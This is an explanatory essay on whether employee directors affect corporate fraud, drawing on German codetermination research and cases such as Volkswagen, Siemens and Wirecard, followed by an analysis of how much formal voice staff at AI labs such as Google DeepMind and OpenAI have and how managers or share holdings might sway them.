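Volkswagen's record alone is not enough to answer this question, because nobody can observe how the same company would have behaved with a different board. Volkswagen is also a biased example, because people study its board for having missed a fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious fraud occurs at 5 of 100 companies with employee directors and 10 of 100 without them. Someone who examined only the five frauds in the first group would find employee directors on every board and might blame them, even though fraud was half as common at companies that had them.

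Researchers therefore compare many companies. The most convincing study measured wages and investment, which are poor measures of honesty. The studies closest to misconduct looked at accounting and taxes, and they show only that some kinds of behavior are more common at companies with employee directors. Large frauds are rare, so most of the evidence on them comes from individual cases.

### What a date in August 1994 made possible

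Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that workers in Norway earn more and have steadier incomes in companies with employee directors. That is because these companies tend to be larger and unionized, and such companies pay better whether or not they have employee directors. Simple comparisons of German companies mislead in the same way, because German law ties board seats mainly to company size.

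A German reform allows a better comparison. Since 1952 nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of its supervisory board seats. In 1994 the conservative-liberal government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the Social Democrats, who controlled the upper chamber of parliament, wanted to keep it. In late May they agreed that existing stock corporations would keep their employee directors, while those founded on or after 10 August would have none unless they grew beyond 500 employees.

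*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares stock corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. A company founded in July and one founded in September faced almost the same economy and laws, but only the first had to have employee directors. If the two groups later differ, the directors are the most likely reason.

This reasoning fails if owners who disliked employee directors waited until August to found their companies, because the younger group would then contain more of them. They had little time to wait, since parliament passed the law within weeks of the compromise. The researchers found no unusual jump in new stock corporations after the cutoff date and no shift in their industries. Older companies could not escape the rule by reincorporating.

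Companies founded earlier may also differ simply because they are older. To allow for this, the researchers used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, as a second comparison:

effect = (older − younger stock corporations) − (older − younger limited liability companies)

In an invented example, if older stock corporations paid 3 percent more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies paid 1 percent more than younger ones, the estimated effect of employee directors would be the difference, 2 percentage points.

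The estimated effects on wages, adjusted for the kind of workers each company employed, ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent. None was clearly different from zero, and the simple comparison ruled out an effect above 4 percent. The share of income going to workers did not rise. Value added per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher at companies with employee directors, which also owned more buildings and machinery. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted the opposite, warning that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up" and that investors would stay away.

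This is the best causal evidence on employee directors in Germany, but it concerns small companies in which shareholders could always outvote those directors. Fewer than 7 percent of the younger stock corporations ever reached 500 employees. Stronger rights may have stronger effects. Jäger and colleagues cite an older study by Jan Svejnar, who compared industries and estimated that the boards introduced in coal and steel in 1951, made up half of employee representatives, raised average wages there by 6 percent.

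Studies in other countries also found modest effects. In 1991 Finland gave staff a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a review by Jäger and Schoefer (2026) of their own and others' research, reports that wages rose slightly afterwards and productivity rose more. Companies did not keep their workforce just below 150 to avoid the rule, which suggests that owners did not consider it very costly. Results were similar in French companies that had to add employee directors from 2015, although French labor relations are much more hostile. Jäger and Schoefer also compared ten major reforms across 14 European countries and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or national income, but these estimates are much less precise.

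Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons why the effects are small. Employee directors are almost always in the minority, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and unions and labor law cover many of the issues the directors might take up. The last two reasons apply fully to Volkswagen, but the first does not, because its ten employee directors can win votes with the state's help.

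### Who keeps the accounts honest?

Managers can make profits look better without breaking the law. They can adjust estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change how the business operates. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 1 million euros and makes and sells 10,000 parts, so 100 euros of those costs are assigned to each part. If it makes 20,000 parts and still sells 10,000, only 50 euros are assigned to each. Reported profit rises by 500,000 euros because half of the fixed costs are now recorded as part of the value of the unsold parts instead of as an expense. The extra production gives workers more hours but doesn't benefit the owners.

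Gleason, Kieback and colleagues (2021) used such choices to test whether employee directors act as monitors or as advocates for their voters' jobs. They studied listed German companies with fewer than 1,000 domestic employees between 2009 and 2015, comparing those just above the 500-employee threshold, where employees get a third of the board seats, with those below it. Their main sample had 978 yearly observations from 214 companies, and their tax sample had 670 from 203.

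The study looked at companies at both extremes as well as the average, because a good monitor stops managers from inflating profits and also from being too cautious. These two effects would cancel out in an average.

| What managers can do | What it means for staff | Pattern where employees had board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Push accounting estimates far up or down | No direct effect on jobs | Fewer extremes in both directions |
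| Make more goods than needed | More work | Higher production, even where it was already excessive |
| Cut administration sharply to lift profit | Lost jobs, pay or training | Fewer deep cuts, but no trimming of bloated budgets |
| Avoid taxes, in companies with few foreign sales | Little risk of jobs moving abroad | Fewer extremes in both directions |
| Avoid taxes, in companies with many foreign sales | Greater risk of jobs moving abroad | Less aggressive avoidance, but no push for more where there was little |

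The pattern suggests that employee directors are good monitors as long as monitoring doesn't hurt the employees who elect them. They seem to tolerate overproduction, which harms the owners but keeps people at work. They also did not restrain aggressive tax avoidance at companies short of money, presumably because the savings helped keep those companies alive.

The diesel fraud helped to sell cars, so it would belong with overproduction in this table. The comparison is limited, though, because directors can see production figures, whereas Volkswagen's managers hid the software. Tolerating a crime is also far more serious than tolerating overproduction.

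These results are correlations. Companies decide how many people they employ, so those above 500 employees may differ from those below in other ways. In the main sample, the larger companies were more profitable and had less debt. Gleason and colleagues repeated their tests at false thresholds between 600 and 1,400 employees, where the law doesn't change, and mostly found no effect. That makes size a less likely explanation, though they still advise caution. The findings on overproduction use only 235 yearly observations.

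Overland and Samani (2022), in *The Sheep Watching the Shepherd*, expected employee directors to improve the quality of reported profits, partly because managers may manipulate profits before wage talks, which employee directors have an obvious interest in preventing. Employee directors also know the company from inside and want it to survive for a long time. The European Accounting Association's post about the article, also titled *The Sheep Watching the Shepherd* (2021), summarized the answer to whether such directors affect earnings quality as "Yes, probably." Gleason and colleagues consider their own results on accounting estimates consistent with this.

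A German study's findings on codetermination and taxes were more favorable. Companies with strong codetermination paid more tax, according to Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2020). Marc Eulerich and Benjamin Fligge examined the accounting of 405 companies and the tax behavior of 317 (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung 2021). They measured the strength of codetermination with an index that covers employees' board seats, seats on board committees, the board's formal powers and whether the company has a European works council.

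The foundation belongs to the German trade union federation, and Fligge thanked it in his dissertation for financing his position. His result may still be right, but a critic would want someone without that tie to repeat it. The result also partly conflicts with a study by Gleason and colleagues, which found that employee directors curbed high tax avoidance but that, where few jobs could move abroad, companies with very low avoidance did somewhat more of it when they had employee directors. The two studies used different samples and measures, and neither can show that the directors caused the difference.

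A seat on the audit committee should matter most for detecting fraud. *Codetermination on the audit committee*, a study of listed German companies from 2013 to 2017, explains why employee representatives on the committee could help or hurt. They may lack accounting expertise and independence from management, but they know what happens in the company and have their own reasons to stop aggressive accounting, since they would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. This matters at Volkswagen, where employee directors hold half the committee's seats.

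Investors were less enthusiastic than the accounting researchers. Petry (2018), in *Mandatory Worker Representation on the Board and Its Effect on Shareholder Wealth*, measured share prices around the steps that led to the Codetermination Act of 1976. On news about the law, companies certain to be affected lost up to 1.5 percent of their value relative to others. Share prices reflect what investors expected, not how the companies later behaved. In a review of the research for the same foundation, Scholz and Armeli concluded that the findings are controversial but mostly positive, especially on operating results and in newer studies (summarized in Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, 2026).

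### Would employee directors stop pollution?

Emissions cheating harms people outside the company, so evidence on profits and wages may be a poor guide to it. *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Gelter 2016) distinguishes a company's treatment of its staff from its effects on outsiders. Employee directors have a clear reason to improve how staff are treated. But if pollution makes production cheaper, staff can benefit through bonuses and more secure jobs, just as shareholders benefit through profits.

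Gelter used Volkswagen as his example of this shared interest. He therefore saw no reason to expect employee directors to make a company more or less responsible toward outsiders, and thought good conduct depended more on effective legal compliance. He also speculated that directors sent by a union might care more about wider political aims than directors who work for the company.

Newer evidence is more hopeful. Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, used interviews and existing data from Germany and found that strong employee voice is a key factor in reducing companies' environmental impact. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of company characteristics that go with a given outcome. It can show that strong employee voice is part of the combinations found in many greener companies, but it does not estimate how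 much pollution would change if a company added employee directors.

The two positions are compatible. Staff may support cleaner production when they expect it to secure their jobs for the next twenty years, as in the shift away from fossil fuels. But for the diesel engineers, obeying the American limits would have immediately made a product harder to sell.

### Siemens paid for a rival to the union

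Siemens, the Munich engineering group, also had a supervisory board with equal numbers of employee and shareholder directors. Whereas Hartz paid a man the staff had already elected, Siemens managers secretly financed a staff association, the AUB, whose candidates competed with IG Metall in works council elections. Between 2001 and 2006 the company paid the AUB's head, Wilhelm Schelsky, about 30 million euros, disguised as payment for consulting work.

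In November 2008 the regional court in Nuremberg-Fürth sentenced Schelsky to four and a half years in prison. Johannes Feldmayer, a former member of Siemens's top management, received a two-year suspended sentence. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2010 that an employer who secretly pays for a group's campaign illegally influences the election. It overturned Feldmayer's conviction for breach of trust because the election rule protects the vote, not the company's money.

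Limits on council members' pay would not have prevented this, because the money paid for the campaign, not anyone's salary. The scheme also shows that managers may try to win over representatives even where relations with the main union are cool and there is no cozy relationship like the one between Hartz and Volkert.

In the same years, Siemens employees paid bribes to win contracts abroad, and by the end of 2008 the company had agreed to pay American and German authorities a total of about 1.6 billion dollars. IG Metall had representatives on the supervisory board throughout, and they did not stop the bribery. They had no reason to protect management, which was secretly working against their union. This weakens the view that employee directors miss crimes because they are close to management.

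### ThyssenKrupp's trips

ThyssenKrupp, a steel and engineering group, used a much milder inducement. In early 2013 German newspapers reported that the company had paid for expensive trips abroad for employee directors, including first-class flights. Bertin Eichler, a member of IG Metall's national leadership and deputy chair of the supervisory board, was one of the travelers.

A supervisory board member has good reasons to visit a foreign plant, so a trip is harder to judge than a secret bonus, but it is also harder to hide. No one has shown that the trips changed a vote. In December 2012, the supervisory board parted with three of the six members of the management board, after the group had already lost billions of euros on new steel mills in Brazil and the United States. Directors who had accepted first-class flights could evidently still help remove executives.

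### Wirecard had no employee directors

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, was in Germany's leading share index when it collapsed in June 2020. It admitted that 1.9 billion euros supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. Its supervisory board consisted only of shareholder representatives and had no audit committee until 2019.

The case shows that a German board without employee directors can miss a huge fraud, so Elson and co-authors' objection that employee directors weaken oversight cannot explain this failure. But the case does not prove that employee directors would have caught the fraud, since they would have relied on the same false accounts that misled the auditors for years.

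The most useful warning came from an employee without a board seat. Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, gave documents to the Financial Times, which began publishing its findings in January 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. An employee director with Gill's documents could have demanded a report from the management board, but Gill, as an employee abroad, would not have been able to vote for employee directors.

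### Other carmakers

Several manufacturers faced accusations similar to those against Volkswagen. They had very different boards.

| Company | Employee directors | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Half the board | Software that cheated emissions tests | Guilty plea in the United States, 2017 |
| Daimler, now Mercedes-Benz | Half the board | Undisclosed software and defeat devices in about 250,000 American diesels | Settlement with US authorities of about 1.5 billion dollars, 2020, without admitting wrongdoing |
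| BMW | Half the board | Wrong software in some diesel cars | German fine of 8.5 million euros, 2019; prosecutors found no deliberate cheating |
| Renault | A minority | Deceiving buyers about diesel emissions | Formal investigation in France from 2021; Renault denied cheating |
| Fiat Chrysler | None on the parent's board | Misleading American regulators about more than 100,000 diesel vehicles | Its US subsidiary pleaded guilty, 2022 |
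| Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary | None | False emissions data for engines over many years | Guilty plea in the United States, 2025 |
| Cummins, an American engine maker | None | Defeat devices in engines for pickup trucks | Agreed to a penalty of 1.675 billion dollars, 2023, without admitting wrongdoing |

Two companies without employee directors pleaded guilty to crimes over emissions cheating, so such directors were not necessary for it. All these manufacturers faced strict American limits, the cost of meeting them and a low risk of detection on the road, whatever their boards looked like. BMW's case suggests that a half-employee board did not make deliberate cheating inevitable.

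The table cannot show whether companies with employee directors cheat more or less than others. It lists only companies that authorities accused, and the authorities chose where to look. American regulators examined diesels much more closely after Volkswagen's admission, and a company that sold few diesels in the United States faced little risk from them. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because a guilty plea is an admission, while a settlement without an admission leaves open whether anyone intended to cheat.

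### Does codetermination change the risk of fraud?

The evidence gives no good reason to think that employee directors greatly raise or lower the risk of fraud. Scandals occurred at Volkswagen and Siemens, which had employee directors, and at Wirecard, Fiat Chrysler and Hino, which did not. The accounting studies suggest that employee directors modestly improve ordinary financial reporting, except when it comes to practices that keep people employed.

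A smaller effect in either direction remains possible, and researchers would struggle to find it. Suppose that 5 percent of large companies commit a serious fraud in ten years and that employee directors reduce this to 3 percent, a valuable improvement. A researcher would need about 1,500 companies with employee directors and 1,500 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. Germany has never had more than about 800 companies with half-employee boards at one time, and few German companies of that size lack them. Many frauds also stay hidden, so a board that is good at uncovering fraud could look worse in the data than one that never notices any.

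The 1994 reform avoids most of these problems, but the companies it affected were small, and employees filled only a third of their board seats. No comparable experiment exists for a company like Volkswagen, so claims that half-employee boards cause or prevent fraud rest on theory or a few famous cases.

### How often do managers buy representatives?

Nobody knows whether companies with employee directors behave better or worse, because there is no count of attempts. The German cases involve three of the country's best-known companies and range from secret bonuses to campaign money and flights. Volkswagen's later salaries are a separate matter because the courts had not finally decided whether the managers who approved them committed a crime.

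Companies can also have reason to bribe employee representatives who have no board seats. In 2021 Fiat Chrysler's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to break American labor law. Between 2009 and 2016 its managers had made more than 3.5 million dollars in illegal payments to officials of the United Auto Workers, the union that negotiated with them over wages. The union had no seats on the parent company's board, but its officials were worth paying because they had power over the contract.

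These are only the known cases, and luck played a large part in exposing them. A manager's drunken behavior in a Berlin hotel ended the trips at Volkswagen, and the Siemens affair surfaced after tax investigators looked into Schelsky. Other cases may never reach a court because nobody entitled to file a complaint wants to. But Germany has many thousands of works councils, and a few scandals in large companies are not evidence that most of their members take money.

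## What formal voice do AI lab staff have, and what could win it over?

As of December 2026, staff at the leading AI labs have almost no formal voice. Employees elect no board members at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. As far as is publicly known, none of the five has recognized a union for its researchers. The closest is Google DeepMind's London office, where about 1,200 people will soon vote on union recognition.

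These staff still have power, because the labs cannot easily replace them. After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, employees helped get him reinstated within five days. But these staff have no elected leader whom a manager could pay as Hartz paid Volkert. A lab that wanted to avoid opposition would have to win over the staff as a whole. Many employees own shares in their lab, which gives them a financial reason to stay quiet.

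### Boards without staff

| Company | Who chooses the board | Standing body for research staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, under the structure adopted in October 2025 | None known |
| Anthropic | Shareholders and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company | None known |
| Google, including DeepMind | Shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes | No recognized union; vote ahead in London |
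| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding a majority of the votes | None known |
| xAI | Its owners, led by Elon Musk | None known |

Security guards are the best-organized workers in the labs' buildings. In September about 14,000 security officers at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorized a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for staffing agencies, so their dispute gives them no say over the labs' products.

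Office workers in Silicon Valley have mostly stayed outside organized labor (KQED, *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, 2026). In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Steinhorn cites figures showing that only 3.7 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent in other work. She attributes this partly to good pay and stock options.

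In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees from dismissal when two or more of them act together over working conditions, even without a union. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 blog post, recommends this route and mentions an existing group that helps interested employees, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The post considers it unlikely that lab staff will form an official union, which would need a majority in a secret ballot. If they did, the employer would have to bargain in good faith but would not have to agree to anything.

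The protection does not cover supervisors, who could include many senior researchers who lead teams. Staff also lose it if they strike over something unrelated to their working conditions. The post argues that many safety issues count as working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers, the size of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs, though a court might take a narrower view. The same act forbids employers to dominate or finance bodies that negotiate with them over working conditions, so an American lab can't simply copy the German works council, which the employer pays for.

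The Alphabet Workers Union has more than 1,000 members at Google's parent company, but Google does not bargain with it. In November 2026 Google announced that schools that turn off its Gemini AI tools would lose access to its search engine from the following year. Hundreds of workers petitioned the company to reverse the decision. Google's leaders acknowledged the petition but did not respond to any specific demand, according to Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026). A software engineer in the education department said most staff had not known of the decision before the public announcement.

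### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, does much of the research behind Gemini. The union drive there grew out of Google's military contracts. In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but removed that promise from its website in February 2025.

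In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

By early May, DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had voted by 98 percent to seek recognition for it and a second union, Unite. Google pointed out that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles recognition disputes in Britain, had published its decisions on an earlier application by the two unions concerning Google UK (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). Google UK still had no recognized union the following spring.

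On 19 May Google refused recognition but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend by agreement, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee decides in such cases whether the proposed group of workers is an appropriate bargaining unit and whether a majority of them support the union, according to its *CAC Part 1 Application Form* (2026).

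On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the vote had not yet taken place. The union wins if more people vote yes than no, and its organizers hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will take part. If 601 did, 301 yes votes would be enough, about a quarter of the office.

Two other British cases suggest that the union could lose. At Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, 75.3 percent of UK voters voted against union recognition in November 2026 on a turnout of 93.2 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The company had fired 31 union members a year earlier, and a tribunal had yet to rule on the dismissals. At an Apple store in Cambridge, the CWU applied for recognition in May 2025, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

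Since 30 October 2026, British unions have had a right to enter workplaces or contact staff online to recruit members. Companies that keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000, according to *顺应新劳工法 谷歌英国允许工会进入办公室招募会员*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao based on Bloomberg. The union Prospect has made access agreements with Google and Meta, as Kelly reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (2026). The Google agreement covers about 7,000 employees but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*. Access lets a union make its case to staff but doesn't oblige the company to negotiate.

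### What the union wants and what it could bargain over

A win would give the unions the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. That right would not cover business strategy or corporate governance, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Most of the demands listed in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* concern strategy or governance.

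| Demand | Would recognition make Google bargain over it? |
|---|---|
| Stop the Israeli and US militaries from using Google's AI | No |
| Restore the promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance | No |
| Create an independent ethics oversight body | No |
| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | Google says no; it is the demand closest to a working condition |

The right to refuse is the most promising of the four, because it concerns what an employer can order an employee to do. Google would also lose less by granting it than by giving up a contract, since someone else could do the work. That makes the right easier to win but limits what it can achieve, because a project continues if 50 researchers refuse it and Google assigns 50 others.

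Google could voluntarily agree to discuss more than the law requires. Union recognition at Rockstar would have given staff the right to be consulted on layoffs and the introduction of AI. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers argue bargaining covers only matters such as holiday pay and hours, not which contracts or technologies staff work on.

A strike might not get around this limit. DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes," in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. But British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as terms and conditions or dismissals. A union that called a strike purely to end a Pentagon contract would risk losing that protection.

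British staff also have a rarely used right to ask for formal arrangements for information and consultation. In companies with at least 50 employees, 2 percent of the workforce can make the request, which would take 24 people in a unit the size of DeepMind's London office. Under the standard terms, the employer must inform elected representatives about the business and consult them on decisions likely to change how people work, but it does not have to follow their advice.

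Even the rights German workers have would not give the union most of what it wants. A works council has no vote on which customers a company takes, and a supervisory board could veto a military contract only if its consent rules covered such deals.

### What staff achieve without a union

So far, lab staff have mainly changed decisions by making them too embarrassing or expensive to keep. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' influence had never been very direct and had always worked by making controversial projects harder for the company to pursue. Wiblin makes the same point about labs in general in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He thinks companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys," which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

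Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who had helped organize the union, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. She published her employment contract, which barred staff for life from criticizing DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend the clause retroactively. Liguori did not believe public protest alone had worked, and HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as saying staff should have gone on strike that year.

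Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), which draws on internal messages, reports that OpenAI employees forced the president, Greg Brockman, to back down in an internal dispute. The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes the company as saying that its investigation had confirmed the breach. Astral Codex Ten contradicted this in November, saying that the accusations seemed to be false.

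A public campaign can therefore change a decision and still leave the people who spoke up unprotected. In 2022 SpaceX, which Musk also runs, fired employees who had circulated an open letter criticizing him. Staff at xAI could reasonably take that as a warning.

### What managers could offer a representative

No public evidence shows that a lab has tried to buy off an elected staff representative. But if a lab had one, its managers could use most of the methods Volkswagen's managers used, and some would be harder to detect.

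Fiat Chrysler's US subsidiary made payments to union officials that broke an American law forbidding employers to give such officials anything beyond their normal wages. But at a lab, much of a researcher's normal pay can come as shares, and managers may decide each year how many more to grant. A generous grant to a cooperative representative would look like a reward for good research. Managers had similar discretion over Osterloh's voluntary bonuses.

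OpenAI has already tied shares to silence, though for departing staff rather than staff representatives. Until May 2024, it asked people who left to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and threatened in its exit papers to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. After the news site Vox reported this, OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

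**Status.** A researcher's standing depends on leading a team and on getting enough computing power to run experiments, and managers control both. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. Ten months later both team leaders left and the company dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. The episode shows how much safety researchers depend on management, though it is not evidence of a bribe. A representative who hoped for a larger share of computing power would have a reason to stay on good terms with executives, and a ban on extra pay would not remove that reason.

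**Access.** The researcher who spoke to Nolan wanted "a seat at the table," perhaps in ethics reviews or on Alphabet's board. Such a seat would let staff influence decisions early, but it could also keep them quiet in public, especially if it came with a duty of secrecy. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never published the members' names, so staff could not ask the board what it had approved.

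A DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that leaders had repeatedly assured staff that the Israeli military used their work only for administrative purposes. Staff who do not work on the contract can hardly check that. On classified networks, even an elected representative would probably need a security clearance to learn how soldiers use a model, and could not then tell the staff who elected them. Unlike Volkswagen's managers, who had to hide the defeat device, a lab can lawfully refuse to explain its classified work.

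Unlike Volkswagen's executives, a lab's leaders can also appeal to their staff's belief that the work serves a moral cause. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at Anthropic were "Dario-pilled," meaning that they trusted their chief executive, Dario Amodei, too much. This is a rival's opinion of people he doesn't work with, and he also said that some Anthropic employees were interested in organizing, partly because they were concerned about who controls the company. Leaders who share their staff's ethical aims may also deserve their trust. Anthropic refused the Pentagon terms that Google accepted, and it did so without a formal staff vote.

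### Shares as a shared interest

The strongest counterpart to Volkswagen at a lab doesn't involve a staff representative. If disclosing a problem would lower the company's value, everyone who holds its shares would lose money, so staff with shares have a financial interest in keeping quiet, as management does, even without a reward from management.

Volkswagen's workers had a small financial stake in the cheating. In the invented example above, each gained 390 euros a year from it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab researcher holds shares worth 2 million dollars and that revealing a safety problem would cut the company's value by 10 percent. The researcher would lose 200,000 dollars, several hundred times the Volkswagen worker's yearly gain.

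If he stays silent and somebody else reveals the problem, he loses the same 200,000 and perhaps another 100,000 because people learn that he knew. Staying silent is the cheaper choice for him as long as

p × 300,000 < 200,000

where p is the chance that the problem comes out anyway. He therefore has a financial reason to speak up only if that chance exceeds two-thirds. If he sells half his shares first, he risks 100,000 by speaking and 200,000 by staying silent and being found out, so the threshold falls to one-half. If he sells all of them, he loses nothing by speaking.

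A share sale thus makes staff more independent once it is complete, but gives them a strong reason to avoid trouble in the weeks before it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private when they arranged such sales, so staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange instead.

DeepMind's staff, by contrast, hold shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so losing one military contract would hardly affect their wealth. That may be one reason the first union drive at a major lab began there, although the Pentagon deal and Britain's labor laws are more direct explanations.

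Shares can also make staff more careful. An employee who holds them for ten years loses money if a hidden danger destroys the company, and one whose shares have made them rich can afford to resign. Kokotajlo's decision shows that some people will speak even when they expect it to cost them a lot.

### The letter that brought Altman back

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with the directors but gave no details. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring him back. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the new board.

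Employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around 86 billion dollars, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. The sale went ahead after he returned.

That timing does not prove that staff signed for the money. The workforce had roughly doubled within the year, so many signers had worked there for only a few months and probably had little to sell. Microsoft had also said it would match their pay. Staff may also have signed because they knew Altman, most of them did not know the directors, and the board would not tell them what he had done. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, but he signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the decision.

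Helen Toner, another of those directors, said in 2024 that employees had believed the company would collapse without Altman and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Toner had lost her seat over the affair and had a reason to favor this account, but her explanation doesn't depend on the share sale. Money, loyalty, fear and lack of information all pushed employees in the same direction, so we can't tell from the letter how much each mattered.

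The episode resembles April 2015 at Volkswagen, when employee directors protected a successful chief executive from a chair who had given no clear reason for turning on him. Volkswagen's employees used votes on a committee, while OpenAI's achieved more without any votes, even though Sutskever owed his seat to the board and not to them. They overturned a check on the chief executive without seeing the evidence against him. An outside law firm later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. That partly supports the staff's choice, but the new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary.

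### Influence or absorption?

In July 2026, AI lab staff published a letter on pacing AI development, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The staff may have persuaded their employers, or the employers may have taken over a demand that might otherwise have been used against them. The second possibility fits Selznick's idea of formal co-optation, which gives critics a public role but little power.

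Executives may also have agreed with the letter from the start. A lab that wants to slow down but fears losing ground to rivals benefits from a call for everyone to slow down, and it gives up nothing by supporting the call until the others act. The endorsement alone is therefore weak evidence of the letter's influence. Better evidence would be a sacrifice that a company would not otherwise have made, with a deadline that staff could check.

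Some of that evidence came in September, when both companies promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. This commitment is more specific than an endorsement, but it is hard to attribute to the letter because several safety incidents had increased the pressure on the labs in the meantime. In November, Astral Codex Ten still listed making companies keep these promises by a fixed date as a task for a future staff organization.

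Both explanations could be partly true. The staff may have made it easier for executives to commit publicly, and the endorsement may have removed the reason for a confrontation. The signers had no standing body, such as a works council, that could report a year later whether the companies had done what they endorsed.

Staff at different labs could also coordinate in ways that their employers can't easily. Competing companies that agree to slow their research may break antitrust law, while agreements between unions get less scrutiny, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its author imagines OpenAI's researchers refusing to build a model that is harder to monitor after Anthropic's researchers promise to do the same. He concedes that this example may be on the border of legality, and other developers could still build the model.

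### Where the comparison with Volkswagen breaks down

Volkswagen's employees have rights that don't depend on how much the company needs them, so they keep their ten board seats even in a year when it wants to cut 50,000 jobs. Lab staff have influence only while their employer fears losing them, and a chief executive can wait until they are easier to replace.

AI lab staff can also leave more easily than Volkswagen's workers. An assembly worker in Wolfsburg has few other employers nearby that pay as well, so he has good reason to fight for changes at Volkswagen. A top researcher can have a job at a rival within weeks. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organization's quality may be the first to leave when it declines, so it loses its most persistent critics. DeepMind's union lost an organizer when Liguori resigned,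 although her departure also brought it publicity.

Accounts differ on how strong the staff's position is now. Current and former Google employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since the Project Maven protest. Steinhorn's sources said that DeepMind had gone years without layoffs and that its personnel department worried about losing people. Both accounts can be right, because a company can lay off staff in one division while competing for researchers in another.

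Volkswagen's representatives mostly defend jobs and pay, while lab staff often organize over how their work affects outsiders, so job guarantees are less likely to keep them silent. But ethical aims divide people too. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American staff worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts. A representative elected to fight one of these issues might have no mandate on the other, and managers could concede whichever was easier for them to give up.

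The labs' own products may reduce their staff's leverage more than anything else does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Claude had produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Merged code is a poor measure of researchers' work as a whole, and people still check the results and decide what to build. If those tasks become the bottleneck, the people who do them will gain leverage, at least for a while.

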